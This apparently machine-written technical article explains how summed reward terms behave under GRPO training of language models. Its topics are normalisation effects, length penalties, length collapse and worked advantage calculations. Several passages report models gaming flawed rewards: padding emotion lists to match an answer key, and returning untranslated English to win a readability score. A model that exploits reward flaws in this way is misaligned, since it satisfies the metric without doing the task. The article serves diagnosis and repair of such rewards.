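# Conflicting reward terms in reinforcement learning of language models: how they fail and how to diagnose and repair them

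## What a multi-term reward is and how a language model is trained on it

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores, called *rewards*, instead of on examples to copy. The model writes several answers to a question, a program or a second model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it late in training, once the model can already write and follow instructions, to improve mathematics, coding, tool use and many other skills.

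A reward can measure a single thing, such as whether the final number in a solution matches the answer key. Developers usually also want the answer to be short enough to generate cheaply, laid out so that a program can find it, and perhaps written in the same language as the question. So they write a separate score, called a *reward term*, for each requirement and add the scores up. This works well enough while the terms agree. When they conflict, the model can raise its total by getting better on one term and worse on another, and sometimes it gets worse on correctness.

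### How a score changes the model

In the field's vocabulary the model in training is the *policy*, and one complete response sampled from it is a *rollout*. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from the quantity that all the methods discussed here try to maximise, the average reward of the policy's own responses:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)]$$

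Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities it gives to responses, and $R(y)$ for the reward of response $y$. Nobody can compute this average exactly, because there are far too many possible responses. But its gradient, the direction in which to move the weights, turns out to be an average as well:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

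A few samples are enough to estimate an average, so we can train the model by sampling some responses, scoring them, and raising the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. The reward enters the update only as a multiplier, so the update doesn't depend on how the reward was calculated.

Raw rewards give noisy updates, though. On an easy prompt where every rollout scores 1, all of them get the same upward push. Subtracting a baseline from the reward removes this shared push without changing the gradient on average. The result is the *advantage*, which measures how much better a rollout did than expected. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

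Older algorithms trained a second network to estimate the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts, first appeared in the DeepSeekMath paper, does without one. It samples a *group* of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with each other:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the group has four rollouts and correctness is the only reward term. If one rollout is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. (Some implementations divide by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation, which gives +1.5 and −0.5.) If two are right, the advantages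 are +1 and −1. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A lone success gets a larger advantage than one of two successes. This is an instance of a bias that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, in which dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

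The algorithm then applies $A_i$ to every token of rollout $i$. A correct solution with a rambling middle gets a single positive $A_i$, so the update reinforces the rambling along with the rest. A clipping rule limits each step by ignoring any further gain once a token's probability has moved too far from its old value, typically about 20%. Then the model samples new groups and the cycle repeats, often for hundreds or thousands of steps.

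### Adding the terms up

With $n$ terms, the reward of a rollout is

$$R=w_1r_1+w_2r_2+\dots+w_nr_n$$

where each $r_k$ scores one quality and the weight $w_k$ sets how much it counts. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe the usual practice: developers sum the terms first and put the total through the GRPO formula as if it were a single score, so that the normalisation acts on the sum and not on its parts. A rollout that beats its group by being right and one that beats it by being short look the same to the update if their totals match.

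Mistral, a French AI company, published a compact example in *Magistral* (2025), the report on its first reasoning model.

| What the rollout does | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| Breaks the required format | 0, and grading stops |
| Keeps the format | 0.1 |
| Gives the correct answer | +0.9 |
| Comes close to the maximum length | from 0 down to −0.1 |
| Uses one language in problem, reasoning and answer | +0.1 |

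The format rule requires exactly one pair of tags around the reasoning, and either a box around a mathematical answer or a marked block around code. Code must pass 20 tests to count as correct. The length penalty is zero for most of the allowed range, falls linearly to −0.1 over a final stretch before the cap, and stays there beyond it. The language term was added because early runs without it often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words in one response.

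With these numbers, a correct, well-formed answer earns between 0.9 and 1.1 and a wrong one between 0 and 0.2, so the small terms cannot outweigh correctness when a group contains both kinds of answer. If every rollout in the group is wrong, only the small terms separate them. Mistral discards groups whose advantages are all zero, but if only some of the wrong answers are in the wrong language, the advantages are not all zero and the model trains on the group.

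### Why developers add secondary terms

Developers add most terms other than correctness after seeing something go wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose reward has five terms, each aimed at a specific failure. The correctness term discourages wrong answers, the grounding term discourages guessing from memory instead of using the retrieved passages, and three penalties discourage too many tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. Across published rewards, the secondary terms that cause the most trouble fall into four kinds.

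A **length penalty** is a reward term that lowers the score of longer responses. Under a correctness term alone, a correct answer earns the same reward with 50 tokens as with 2,000, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, but long answers cost more money and take more time. Responses also tend to get longer during training. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that they lengthened rapidly when NVIDIA trained on a reward for human preferences. NVIDIA added a bonus for the shorter responses in each group, restricted to high-scoring ones, and cut verbosity by 30% without losing accuracy. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) reports the same growth in a later, smaller model, in both the reasoning and the final answers, and stronger length penalties were part of the fix.

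Developers also add penalties for reasons other than cost. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a variant of a coding model that was meant to answer briefly without visible reasoning, but still reasoned aloud and repeatedly wrote "wait" in its mathematics answers. The developers reduced the reward for each correct answer according to how many such words it contained. Late in training, the average mathematics rollout had 7.3 of these words without the penalty and 0.6 with it.

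Some reward terms encourage longer answers. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a model for science and mathematics students that, when trained on accuracy alone, often stopped as soon as it had the correct answer and explained too little. Its developers introduced one term that grows with the length of the written solution and another for the balance between reasoning and solution. They multiplied these terms by the accuracy score instead of adding them, so a wrong answer gets no reward, however long it is. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) instead uses a sum in which no term checks whether the medicine is correct. Its reward rises with length up to 50 words, is higher for answers with a high share of distinct words and a sentence-ending mark, and is reduced by 0.3 for answers under five words.

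**Format.** A *format reward* is given for output that follows a required structure. A grading program needs this structure to find the answer before checking it, and the software that later uses the model has similar needs. *Train Long, Think Short* (Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025) separately rewards well-formed tags around the reasoning and around the answer, in a weighted sum with correctness and length. Its length term fits neither of the previous two headings because it rises until the response reaches a token budget and then falls, so it rewards both padding a short response and trimming a long one.

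Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model tries, and it reduces exploration by narrowing what the model tries. *Jais 3* (2026) documents this narrowing in a family of Arabic-centred models. Over 200 rounds of training, the geometric mean probability of the tokens the models sampled rose from 36–61% to 66–94% (average log-probabilities rose from between −1.02 and −0.49 to between −0.42 and −0.06). For all but the smallest model, the share of groups in which all 16 rollouts got the same reward rose from 9–23% to 30–57%. Part of that increase reflects success, since a solved prompt also produces identical rewards, but the model learns nothing from these groups in either case.

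An *exploration bonus* rewards varied, uncertain or novel outputs to slow this narrowing. Developers can also omit it, as in the Jais 3 runs, which had no bonus for randomness. Mistral raised the upper clipping limit so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens could increase more, and found that one line of the system prompt, "Be as casual and as long as you want", made the outputs more varied. That line also encourages long answers, which the length penalty discourages near the cap.

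*Jais 3* also shows how far a single reward can go in combining these wishes. For instruction-following prompts, each with up to five checkable constraints, the reward is

$$\tilde R=s-0.4\,P_{\text{rep}}-0.3\,P_{\text{short}}-0.1\,P_{\text{long}}-0.2\,P_{\text{lang}}$$

where $s$ is the share of constraints the answer meets and the four penalties, each between 0 and 1, punish repetition, shortness, excess length and the wrong script. A brevity term and an added-length term sit side by side here. They do not collide, because each is zero between a floor and a ceiling on length, and the shortness penalty applies only when the answer already meets at least 80% of its constraints. Severe failures then cap the total. Take an answer that meets every constraint at half the floor length: it loses 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.075. At a fifth of the floor the penalty alone would still leave it about 0.81, but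 a cap for very short answers brings it down to 0.2. The advantage is the reward minus the mean of the 16 rollouts, without the division by the standard deviation.

### Conflict, unequal ease and bad measurement

When a training run on a multi-term reward goes wrong, the terms often do not conflict, although people tend to say they do. The right repair depends on the cause of the failure.

In a true trade-off, improving one quality makes another worse. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) offers a plausible example. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on CL-bench from 22.8 to 24.6 and made its reasoning much longer. The developers then added a length penalty that began at 8,000 tokens of reasoning and removed the entire reward after 16,000. The reasoning became much shorter, but the score fell to 20.91, lower than before any reinforcement learning. They suspect that the tasks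 needed the extra steps. The size of the loss depends on the strength of the penalty. In a small experiment, *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026) compared two length rewards on a model that averaged 73.5 across benchmarks without either. An aggressive reward cut its reasoning by 50.7% and lowered the average to 73.0, while a smoother one cut it by 35.3% and raised the average to 74.3. The half-point drop is weak evidence on its own, but accuracy under the aggressive reward also stalled and then dipped late in training. It looks as though the model could lose about a third of its reasoning without scoring lower, but not much more.

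Terms can also be compatible and differ only in how easy they are to satisfy. A response can have its tags in order and be correct, but tags are quicker to learn than mathematics, and Liu and colleagues found that a model often optimizes the much easier reward whatever the weights. The imbalance may fade by itself. *Mental-R1* (2026) explains that once every rollout in a group keeps the format, the format term is the same for all of them, so subtracting the mean removes it and only correctness distinguishes them. Format is not always the easier term, however. In the tool-calling run that *SAW* (2026) plots, correctness levelled off quickly while the format score was still changing, so a designer has to look at the curves to know which term is easier.

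If a term measures its goal badly, the model can score well without doing well. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name the emotions in a video, with a metric that ignored synonyms. The metric did not penalize extra words, and each one was another chance to match the answer key, so the model produced long lists of emotions. To counter this, the developers multiplied the score by a penalty on the number of words. *How2Everything* (2026), on writing step-by-step instructions, reports that Qwen3-8B scored 67.00 with no length term, and its answers averaged 149 tokens. With a length term, it scored 48.62 and its answers averaged 97 tokens, the same as the reference answers.

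As in the CL-bench result, adding a length term here lowered both length and score. However, How2Everything interprets the 18-point drop as the removal of points that the scorer had wrongly given for wordiness. That interpretation is probably right, given how closely the shorter answers match the references, but the two scores alone cannot prove it. Telling a trade-off from a bad measure takes evidence from outside the reward, such as a different grader or a person reading the outputs.

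### Two meanings of "reward collapse"

The literature uses "reward collapse" for two unrelated failures. Lee and colleagues use it for a change in the model's behaviour, in which responses become too short to reason in and accuracy falls with them. On one mathematics benchmark, they count a run as collapsed when responses average under 500 reasoning tokens and accuracy is at least 5% below its peak for 200 training steps or more. Liu and colleagues use it for a problem in the advantage calculation, which gives the same advantage to rollouts with different combinations of term scores. For example, in a group of two, total rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same pair of advantages as totals of 0 and 2. *SAW* follows this second usage.

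Either failure can occur in a run without the other, but a search for the phrase returns papers on both. Clearer names are *length collapse* for the shrinking responses and *signal collapse* for advantages that no longer distinguish between rollouts.

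## Working out on paper what the summed reward pays for

A designer can find many conflicts between reward terms before training by calculating the rewards for a few made-up responses. The first step is to rank typical responses by total reward and check whether the order is the intended one. The second is to compute the advantages those rewards produce, because the model learns from advantages, and a sensible ranking can still produce bad ones.

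### Ranking typical responses

A designer can check the summed reward by listing the responses the model is likely to give (correct and short, correct and long, wrong and short, wrong and long, badly formatted, cut off at the token limit, empty), scoring each with the full reward, and sorting them by score. If a short wrong answer ever scores higher than a long correct one, the reward favours giving up on problems that need long solutions. To prevent this, the reward gap between correct and wrong answers must exceed the combined range of all the other terms, as it easily does in Magistral's reward.

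Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, used a reward that can fail. They trained a model to follow instructions such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", with the reward

$$r=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]-0.0003\,|n_{\text{target}}-n|$$

where $n$ is the length of the response and the target lies between 100 and 4,000 tokens. A correct answer that misses its target by more than 3,333 tokens scores below a wrong answer that hits it. If the prompt asks for 100 tokens and the model solves the problem in 4,000, it gets −0.17, while a wrong guess of exactly 100 tokens gets 0. That may be acceptable in a model whose main job is to obey the requested length. But when *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes this penalty as a tie-breaker, the description is accurate only for misses of less than 3,333 tokens.

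The weight also has to shrink as the range of lengths grows. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a Korean reasoning model trained with the same penalty and budgets of up to 16,384 tokens. At a weight of 0.0003, a correct answer that used half of the largest budget would lose 2.46 points, far more than the reward for being correct.

It's safer to run this check on the longest plausible response than on the average one. In *APR*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) penalised only the tokens a model generates while rechecking an answer it has already reached, and only when the answer is correct. This tail of rechecking averaged about 1,400 tokens, so they kept the weight below 0.0006 to make the typical reward positive, and used 0.0005 for their 7B model. But responses in training could run to 8,192 tokens, and as the formula is written, a correct answer with a tail of more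 than 2,000 tokens gets a negative reward, which is worse than the 0 for a wrong answer.

The same work shows why truncated responses belong on the list. If complete but wrong answers could score below zero while truncated ones scored zero, the model would earn more reward by never finishing. Chang and colleagues avoided this by giving every wrong answer exactly zero.

### Computing the advantages

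A reward equal to correctness (1 or 0) minus 0.3 times length in tokens divided by 8,000 passes the ranking check. For answers of up to 8,000 tokens, every correct answer scores at least 0.7 and every wrong answer scores at most 0. This is a rounded version of a reward that Lee and colleagues used to train a model, which later underwent length collapse.

The table gives the advantages for two groups of four rollouts. In the first group, two answers are correct, and the rewards have a mean of 0.369 and a standard deviation of 0.487. In the second group, every answer is wrong, and the rewards have a mean of −0.1125 and a standard deviation of only 0.0593.

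| Group | Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Correct, 6,000 tokens | 0.7750 | +0.83 |
| Mixed | Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.9250 | +1.14 |
| Mixed | Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.0375 | −0.83 |
| Mixed | Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −0.1875 | −1.14 |
| All wrong | Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.0375 | +1.26 |
| All wrong | Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −0.0750 | +0.63 |
| All wrong | Wrong, 4,000 tokens | −0.1500 | −0.63 |
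| All wrong | Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −0.1875 | −1.26 |

In the mixed group, the update makes both correct answers more likely and both wrong ones less likely, and length only changes the amounts. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens has a reward of −0.0375 in both groups, but its advantage is −0.83 in the mixed group and +1.26 in the all-wrong group. The update therefore reinforces it more strongly in the all-wrong group than it reinforces either correct answer in the mixed group. Without the length term, the all-wrong group would have no effect on the model.

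The difference can be even larger per token. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that the original GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses, so a short response's advantage is spread over fewer tokens. Each token of the 1,000-token wrong answer gets about 2.2 times the push of a token in the 2,000-token correct answer. DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which removes this extra factor but leaves the advantages unchanged.

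How much this matters depends on how often such groups occur. Lee and colleagues calculate that with 16 rollouts and a 20% chance of success on each, all 16 fail 2.8% of the time. If the chance of success is 5%, all 16 fail 44% of the time. These probabilities apply to a single prompt, and a dataset with good average accuracy can still contain many prompts that the model almost never solves.

### Why a tiny weight acts like a large one

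Write the length penalty as $\lambda\ell/L$, where $\lambda$ is its weight, $\ell$ the length of a response and $L$ the fixed scale (0.3 and 8,000 above). In an all-wrong group the penalty is the whole reward, so

$$r_i=-\frac{\lambda\ell_i}{L},\qquad \operatorname{mean}(r)=-\frac{\lambda\bar\ell}{L},\qquad \operatorname{std}(r)=\frac{\lambda\sigma_\ell}{L}$$

with $\bar\ell$ the mean length and $\sigma_\ell$ the standard deviation of the lengths. The advantage is then

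$$A_i=\frac{-\lambda(\ell_i-\bar\ell)/L}{\lambda\sigma_\ell/L}=\frac{\bar\ell-\ell_i}{\sigma_\ell}$$

and $\lambda$ has disappeared. A weight of 0.003 would produce the same +1.26 as a weight of 0.3. In an all-correct group each reward is 1 higher, and so is the mean, so the subtraction removes the 1 and leaves the same expression. Four correct answers of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens get +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, and the update makes the two longer ones less likely although they are correct.

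Chang and colleagues derive this cancellation for all-correct groups. They note that the weight starts to matter once $\lambda\sigma_\ell/L$ is as small as $\varepsilon$, the small constant that training code usually adds to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. This rarely helps, and in the all-wrong group above, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.00001, the weight would have to fall to about 0.00005 to halve the advantages.

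In mixed groups the weight works as expected, because the gap between correct and wrong answers dominates the standard deviation. With a weight of 0.3, an answer that is 1,000 tokens shorter gains 0.077 in advantage in the mixed group and 0.63 in the all-wrong one. Cutting the weight to 0.03 lowers the first figure to 0.0075 but leaves the second at 0.63. Tuning the weight therefore affects only the groups where the penalty was already doing the least damage. It can still help. When Chang and colleagues trained a 1.5B model with GRPO, a weight of 0.0002 gave 4.0% higher accuracy than 0.0005, with a slightly smaller cut in length.

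Groups that are nearly all correct or nearly all wrong fall in between. If a share $p$ of the group is correct, a correct rollout gets a negative advantage when

$$\frac{\lambda(\ell_i-\bar\ell)}{L}>1-p$$

and a wrong rollout gets a positive one when $\lambda(\bar\ell-\ell_i)/L>p$. With 15 of 16 answers correct and the weight at 0.3, the update pushes down any correct answer more than 1,667 tokens longer than the group's mean. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, analyse groups in which most answers are correct and conclude that some correct answers must get a negative advantage however small the penalty. Their derivation ignores the wrong answers' effect on the mean, so the conclusion is exact only when every answer is correct. With even one wrong answer in the group, a small enough penalty leaves all the correct ones positive.

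Any secondary term can dominate in this way. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows that dividing by the standard deviation gives the rewards for every prompt unit variance, which magnifies very small differences, including noise, to around one. In its experiments, dropping the division helped when the rewards were dense and noisy, and made little difference in mathematics with exact rewards of 0 or 1. Adding a length penalty to exact rewards makes them dense and noisy, since two wrong answers almost never have exactly the same length.

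DAPO avoids the problem by discarding groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong and replacing them with new ones. This works only if the filter checks correctness. Mistral's filter removes only groups with zero advantages, so it would keep these groups.

### How large an advantage can get

In all-wrong groups, the advantages stay bounded as the lengths become more alike, although Lee and colleagues write that they diverge to infinity. In their own example with two rollouts, the advantages are exactly +1 and −1 whether the lengths differ by 10 tokens or by 1,000.

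A bound for any group size follows from two facts, which *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) states in the course of another proof. The advantages in a group add up to zero, and their mean square is 1, so that their squares add up to the group size $G$. Suppose one rollout has advantage $a$. The other $G-1$ must add up to $-a$, and their squares are smallest when they share it equally, which makes the sum of those squares at least $a^2/(G-1)$. Hence

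$$a^2+\frac{a^2}{G-1}\le G\quad\Longrightarrow\quad |a|\le\sqrt{G-1}$$

The limit is 1.73 for a group of four and 3.87 for a group of 16. (With the $G-1$ version of the standard deviation, the limits are 1.5 and 3.75.) A rollout reaches the limit when all the others tie below it. If three wrong answers have 3,000 tokens and a fourth has 2,900, the shorter one gets +1.73, the same as a lone correct answer gets among three wrong ones when correctness is the only term.

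Each token of difference in length has a larger effect on the advantage as the lengths converge. When two rollouts differ by 10 tokens, each of those tokens accounts for 100 times as much advantage as when they differ by 1,000. Lee and colleagues are therefore right that the normalisation amplifies length differences, but any explanation of length collapse has to rely on many bounded advantages pushing in the same direction, not on infinite spikes.

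### Influence is weight times spread

The cancellation is an extreme case of a general rule. Let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of term $k$ within a group, and $z_{k,i}$ the number of standard deviations by which rollout $i$ beats the group's mean on that term. The GRPO advantage can then be rewritten as

$$A_i=\sum_k\frac{w_k\sigma_k}{\sigma_R}\,z_{k,i},\qquad \sigma_R^2=\sum_k\sum_m w_kw_m\operatorname{Cov}(r_k,r_m)$$

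A term's influence depends on its weight times its spread, so a format term stops having influence once every rollout satisfies it. Correctness has a spread of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the fraction of the group that is correct. This is 0.5 when half the group is correct, 0.24 when one answer in 16 is, and zero when none is. As a prompt gets harder, the secondary terms therefore gain influence even if their weights stay the same.

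Covariance matters too, because terms that tend to rise together reinforce each other and terms that move in opposite directions partly cancel. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a term's influence by its correlation with the advantage. With weights written out, their result is

$$\operatorname{Corr}(r_k,A)=\frac{w_k\sigma_k+\sum_{m\neq k}\rho_{km}\,w_m\sigma_m}{\sigma_R}$$

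where $\rho_{km}$ is the correlation between terms $k$ and $m$. In the mixed group above, correctness has a weight times spread of 0.5 and brevity one of 0.077. The correct answers are longer on average, 4,000 tokens against 3,000, so the two terms have a correlation of −0.24. Correctness then has a correlation of 0.99 with the advantage, and brevity one of −0.09. In other words, this group slightly favours longer answers in spite of the penalty. In the all-wrong group brevity's correlation is 1.

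The sign of the covariance varies between models. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base's wrong answers tended to be longer than its correct ones during GRPO training, so brevity and correctness would have a positive covariance in a typical mixed group.

Ichihara and colleagues simulated two independent rewards with equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5. By the formula, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. They then trained models to translate English into Japanese, with equally weighted rewards for accuracy and readability. Readability had the larger spread in the run they plot. A Llama-based model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model returned a simple English sentence instead of a Japanese translation and scored 0.99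 for readability.

A term with a wide spread also controls the size of the whole update, since it makes up most of $\sigma_R$. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four rollouts and three terms in which the third term supplies 91.1% of the variance. From the paper's figures, that term's correlation with the advantage is 0.98, against about 0.31 for each of the others. This imbalance is already there when the developer adds up the terms. Dividing by $\sigma_R$ scales every rollout in the group equally, so it only changes how much one group counts relative to another.

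To measure all of these quantities before training, it is enough to sample groups of responses from the starting model on a few hundred prompts, score each reward term separately, and compute the spreads and covariances within each group. Averaging over the whole dataset would hide the groups in which every response is wrong.

### Common length terms put through the checks

The table shows the results of both checks for the main designs. It lists the GRPO advantages for rollouts of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens, in that order.

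| Length term | Can a wrong answer outrank a correct one? | All wrong | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty, 0.3 × length/8,000 | No, up to 8,000 tokens | +1.26, +0.63, −0.63, −1.26 | Same |
| Fixed target (Aggarwal and Welleck), here 2,000 tokens | Yes, if it is over 3,333 tokens closer to the target | +0.45, +1.34, −0.45, −1.34 | Same |
| Soft cutoff near a cap (*DAPO*) | No, with correctness scored +1 or −1 | All 0 at these lengths | Same |
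| Group-relative, all answers (Kimi k1.5) | No, at a weight of 1 | +0.90, +0.90, −0.30, −1.51 | +1.26, +0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |
| Group-relative, correct answers only (Arora and Zanette) | No, for weights below 1 | All 0 | +1.24, +0.68, −0.68, −1.24 |

**Fixed targets.** The penalty applies to answers either shorter or longer than the target, so when every answer in a group is wrong, the update favours whichever is closest to the target, which can encourage padding. Aggarwal and Welleck's second version sets a maximum length instead. A wrong answer gets 0, so a group with only wrong answers produces no signal. A correct answer gets 0.5 if it uses exactly its budget, rising to 1 at 1,667 tokens under budget and falling to 0 at 1,667 tokens over. Beyond that point, a correct answer scores the same as a wrong one.

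**Soft cutoffs.** DAPO's length penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then falls linearly to −1 at 20,480. A correct answer of that length still gets 0, while a short wrong one gets −1. If a designer copied the penalty into a reward that scores correctness as 1 or 0, both would get 0. If all 16 rollouts in a group are wrong and only one exceeds 16,384 tokens, that rollout gets a normalized advantage of −3.87 and the others get +0.26 each, whether it overran by 100 tokens or by 4,000. DAPO avoids this because its filter discards all-wrong groups. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) tests a similar cutoff that applies only to correct answers, which also prevents the problem.

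**Group-relative terms** compare each response with others to the same prompt, so that hard problems can keep longer answers. The term used for the reasoning model Kimi k1.5, as Li and colleagues describe it, gives the shortest response in the group +0.5 and the longest −0.5, but a wrong answer can't score above zero. *ERR+* (2026) also avoids rewarding short wrong answers, by penalising excess length and giving no bonus for brevity. Under GRPO, this protection fails when every answer in the group is wrong. The penalties on the longer answers pull the group's mean below zero, so the short answers end up above it, which produces the two advantages of +0.90.

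**Correct-only terms.** *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) penalises length only in correct answers, and limits the penalty so that a correct answer always scores more than a wrong one. Multiplying the length score by correctness has the same effect when correctness is 1 or 0. Wrong answers then all score the same, so a group with only wrong answers produces no signal.

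*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) objects that in mixed groups the wrong answers, which score zero, lower the baseline for the correct ones. In the mixed group above, correct answers averaging 4,000 tokens would be measured against a length baseline of 2,000. The algebra is right, but the effect is small here. With a correct-only version of the 0.3 penalty, the four advantages are +0.82, +1.17, −0.99 and −0.99. The two correct answers average +0.99, compared with +1.00 without a length term, and the baseline doesn't affect the gap in reward between them.

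Groups in which every answer is correct are the weak point, because their rewards then differ only by length. Arora and Zanette's own training code doesn't divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, so their weight still controls the strength of the length penalty in these groups. But they divide each length by the spread of the correct lengths before scoring it, and Li and colleagues point out that this magnifies small differences when a model answers an easy prompt in nearly the same way every time. Correct answers of 1,990, 2,000 and 2,010 tokens get the same length scores as answers of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000.

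## Length penalties and the collapse into answers that are too short

When the answers in a group are all wrong or all correct, a length penalty of any weight pushes the model towards shorter answers at full strength. Lee and colleagues, mostly at Korea University, ran the most direct experiment on whether this pressure ruins a model. They varied the length reward used to train one small model, kept the other settings fixed, and watched for length collapse.

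### A sweep over the penalty on wrong answers

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,200 steps on about 15,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per group and up to 8,192 reasoning tokens per rollout. Before this training, the model already solved 88.8% of MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. They defined collapse on MATH-500 as using under 500 reasoning tokens, with accuracy at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps. Because they tested the model only every 200 steps, meeting this definition takes two tests in a row.

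In the main experiment, correct answers earn a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity in every run. The runs differ in $\beta$, the weight of a second length term that applies to wrong answers:

$$r=c+0.3\,c\,(1-\ell/L)-\beta\,(1-c)(1-\ell/L)$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ is the number of reasoning tokens and $L$ is the limit of 8,192. Responses with valid tags and a boxed answer also receive a format reward of 1. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and the mean number of tokens per response.

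| Step | β = 0, first seed | β = 0, second seed | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 86.8%, 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0%, 3,937 | 80.6%, 1,634 | 76.0%, 1,598 | 83.8%, 1,823 | 87.6%, 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 62.8%, 832 | 82.8%, 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 87.8%, 2,571 | 55.8%, 984 | 62.4%, 881 | 56.0%, 594 | 67.8%, 1,392 |
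| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 | 61.8%, 991 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

All three runs with a non-zero $\beta$, the weight on the length term for wrong answers, collapsed, even at 0.01, a thirtieth of the weight on correct answers. With $\beta$ at zero, one random seed ended at 84.4% and the other at 59.6%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a length term on wrong answers makes collapse almost inevitable, and that removing it is necessary to prevent collapse but not enough.

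Five runs are too few for that conclusion. If $\beta$ had no effect and four of the five runs were going to collapse anyway, the one survivor would still be a $\beta=0$ run 40% of the time.

The model that counted as stable also got worse at harder problems. Its score on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 such problems, fell from 55.3% before training to 33.2%, and it solved three of the 30 problems on AIME 2025, down from nine. It counts as stable because the criterion is based on MATH-500, where it ended 4.2 points below its peak.

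### Does the penalty on wrong answers explain the collapse?

Lee and colleagues describe two ways that length penalties shorten answers. In groups with both right and wrong answers, each extra token in a wrong answer slightly lowers its advantage, and the effect adds up over many steps. In groups where every answer is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length, and the advantages supposedly grow very large as the lengths converge.

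The paper's analysis gives a wrong answer the reward $-\beta\ell$, which falls as the answer gets longer, but its reward formula gives $-\beta(1-\ell/L)$, which rises. At $\beta=0.10$, the formula gives −0.10 to a wrong answer with no reasoning and 0 to one that uses all 8,192 tokens. The appendix prints the same formula for each of the three settings, so this isn't a slip in a single equation. The published baselines in the comparison don't fit the analysis much better.

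| Reward | Score of a wrong answer | Wrong answers it favours | MATH-500 at step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0, second seed | 0 | Neither | 59.6%, 591 tokens |
| β = 0.01 to 0.10 | −β(1 − ℓ/L) | Longer | 61.8–66.2%, 901–1,453 tokens |
| ReCut | −1/length | Longer | 65.6%, 943 tokens |
| GRPO-LEAD | −1 | Neither | 55.8%, 1,005 tokens |
| GRPO+LP | −0.3ℓ/L | Shorter | 68.0%, 561 tokens |

All of these runs collapsed, but only GRPO+LP, which subtracts 0.3 × length/8,192 from the reward for every answer, penalises long wrong answers. If the training code matches the printed formulas, the likelier cause is the reward for short correct answers, which all the runs share. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time will get all 16 answers in a group right about 44% of the time, and the rewards in those groups differ only by length. A model that starts at 88.8% on MATH-500 probably meets many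 such problems in training. If the code used the opposite sign, a penalty on long wrong answers might still explain the collapse, but then the published formulas are wrong.

The results fit the printed version somewhat better. Among the four collapsed runs in the sweep, final answers were longer when $\beta$ was larger (591, 901, 991 and 1,453 tokens), and the runs with the two largest values collapsed later than the others. A term that favours long wrong answers would have this effect. The one reward that favours short wrong answers also produced the shortest responses. Lee and colleagues state that larger values of $\beta$ generally speed up the shrinking, but their table doesn't show this. With one run per setting, the pattern could be due to chance.

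The two forces don't account for the result at $\beta=0.01$. In a mixed group with 70% correct answers, a 1,000-token difference in length between two wrong answers changes their advantages by less than 0.003, compared with 0.08 for two correct answers. The advantages can't explode, because none can exceed 3.87 in a group of 16. An all-wrong group does push at full strength however small $\beta$ is, but in the printed formula it pushes towards longer answers.

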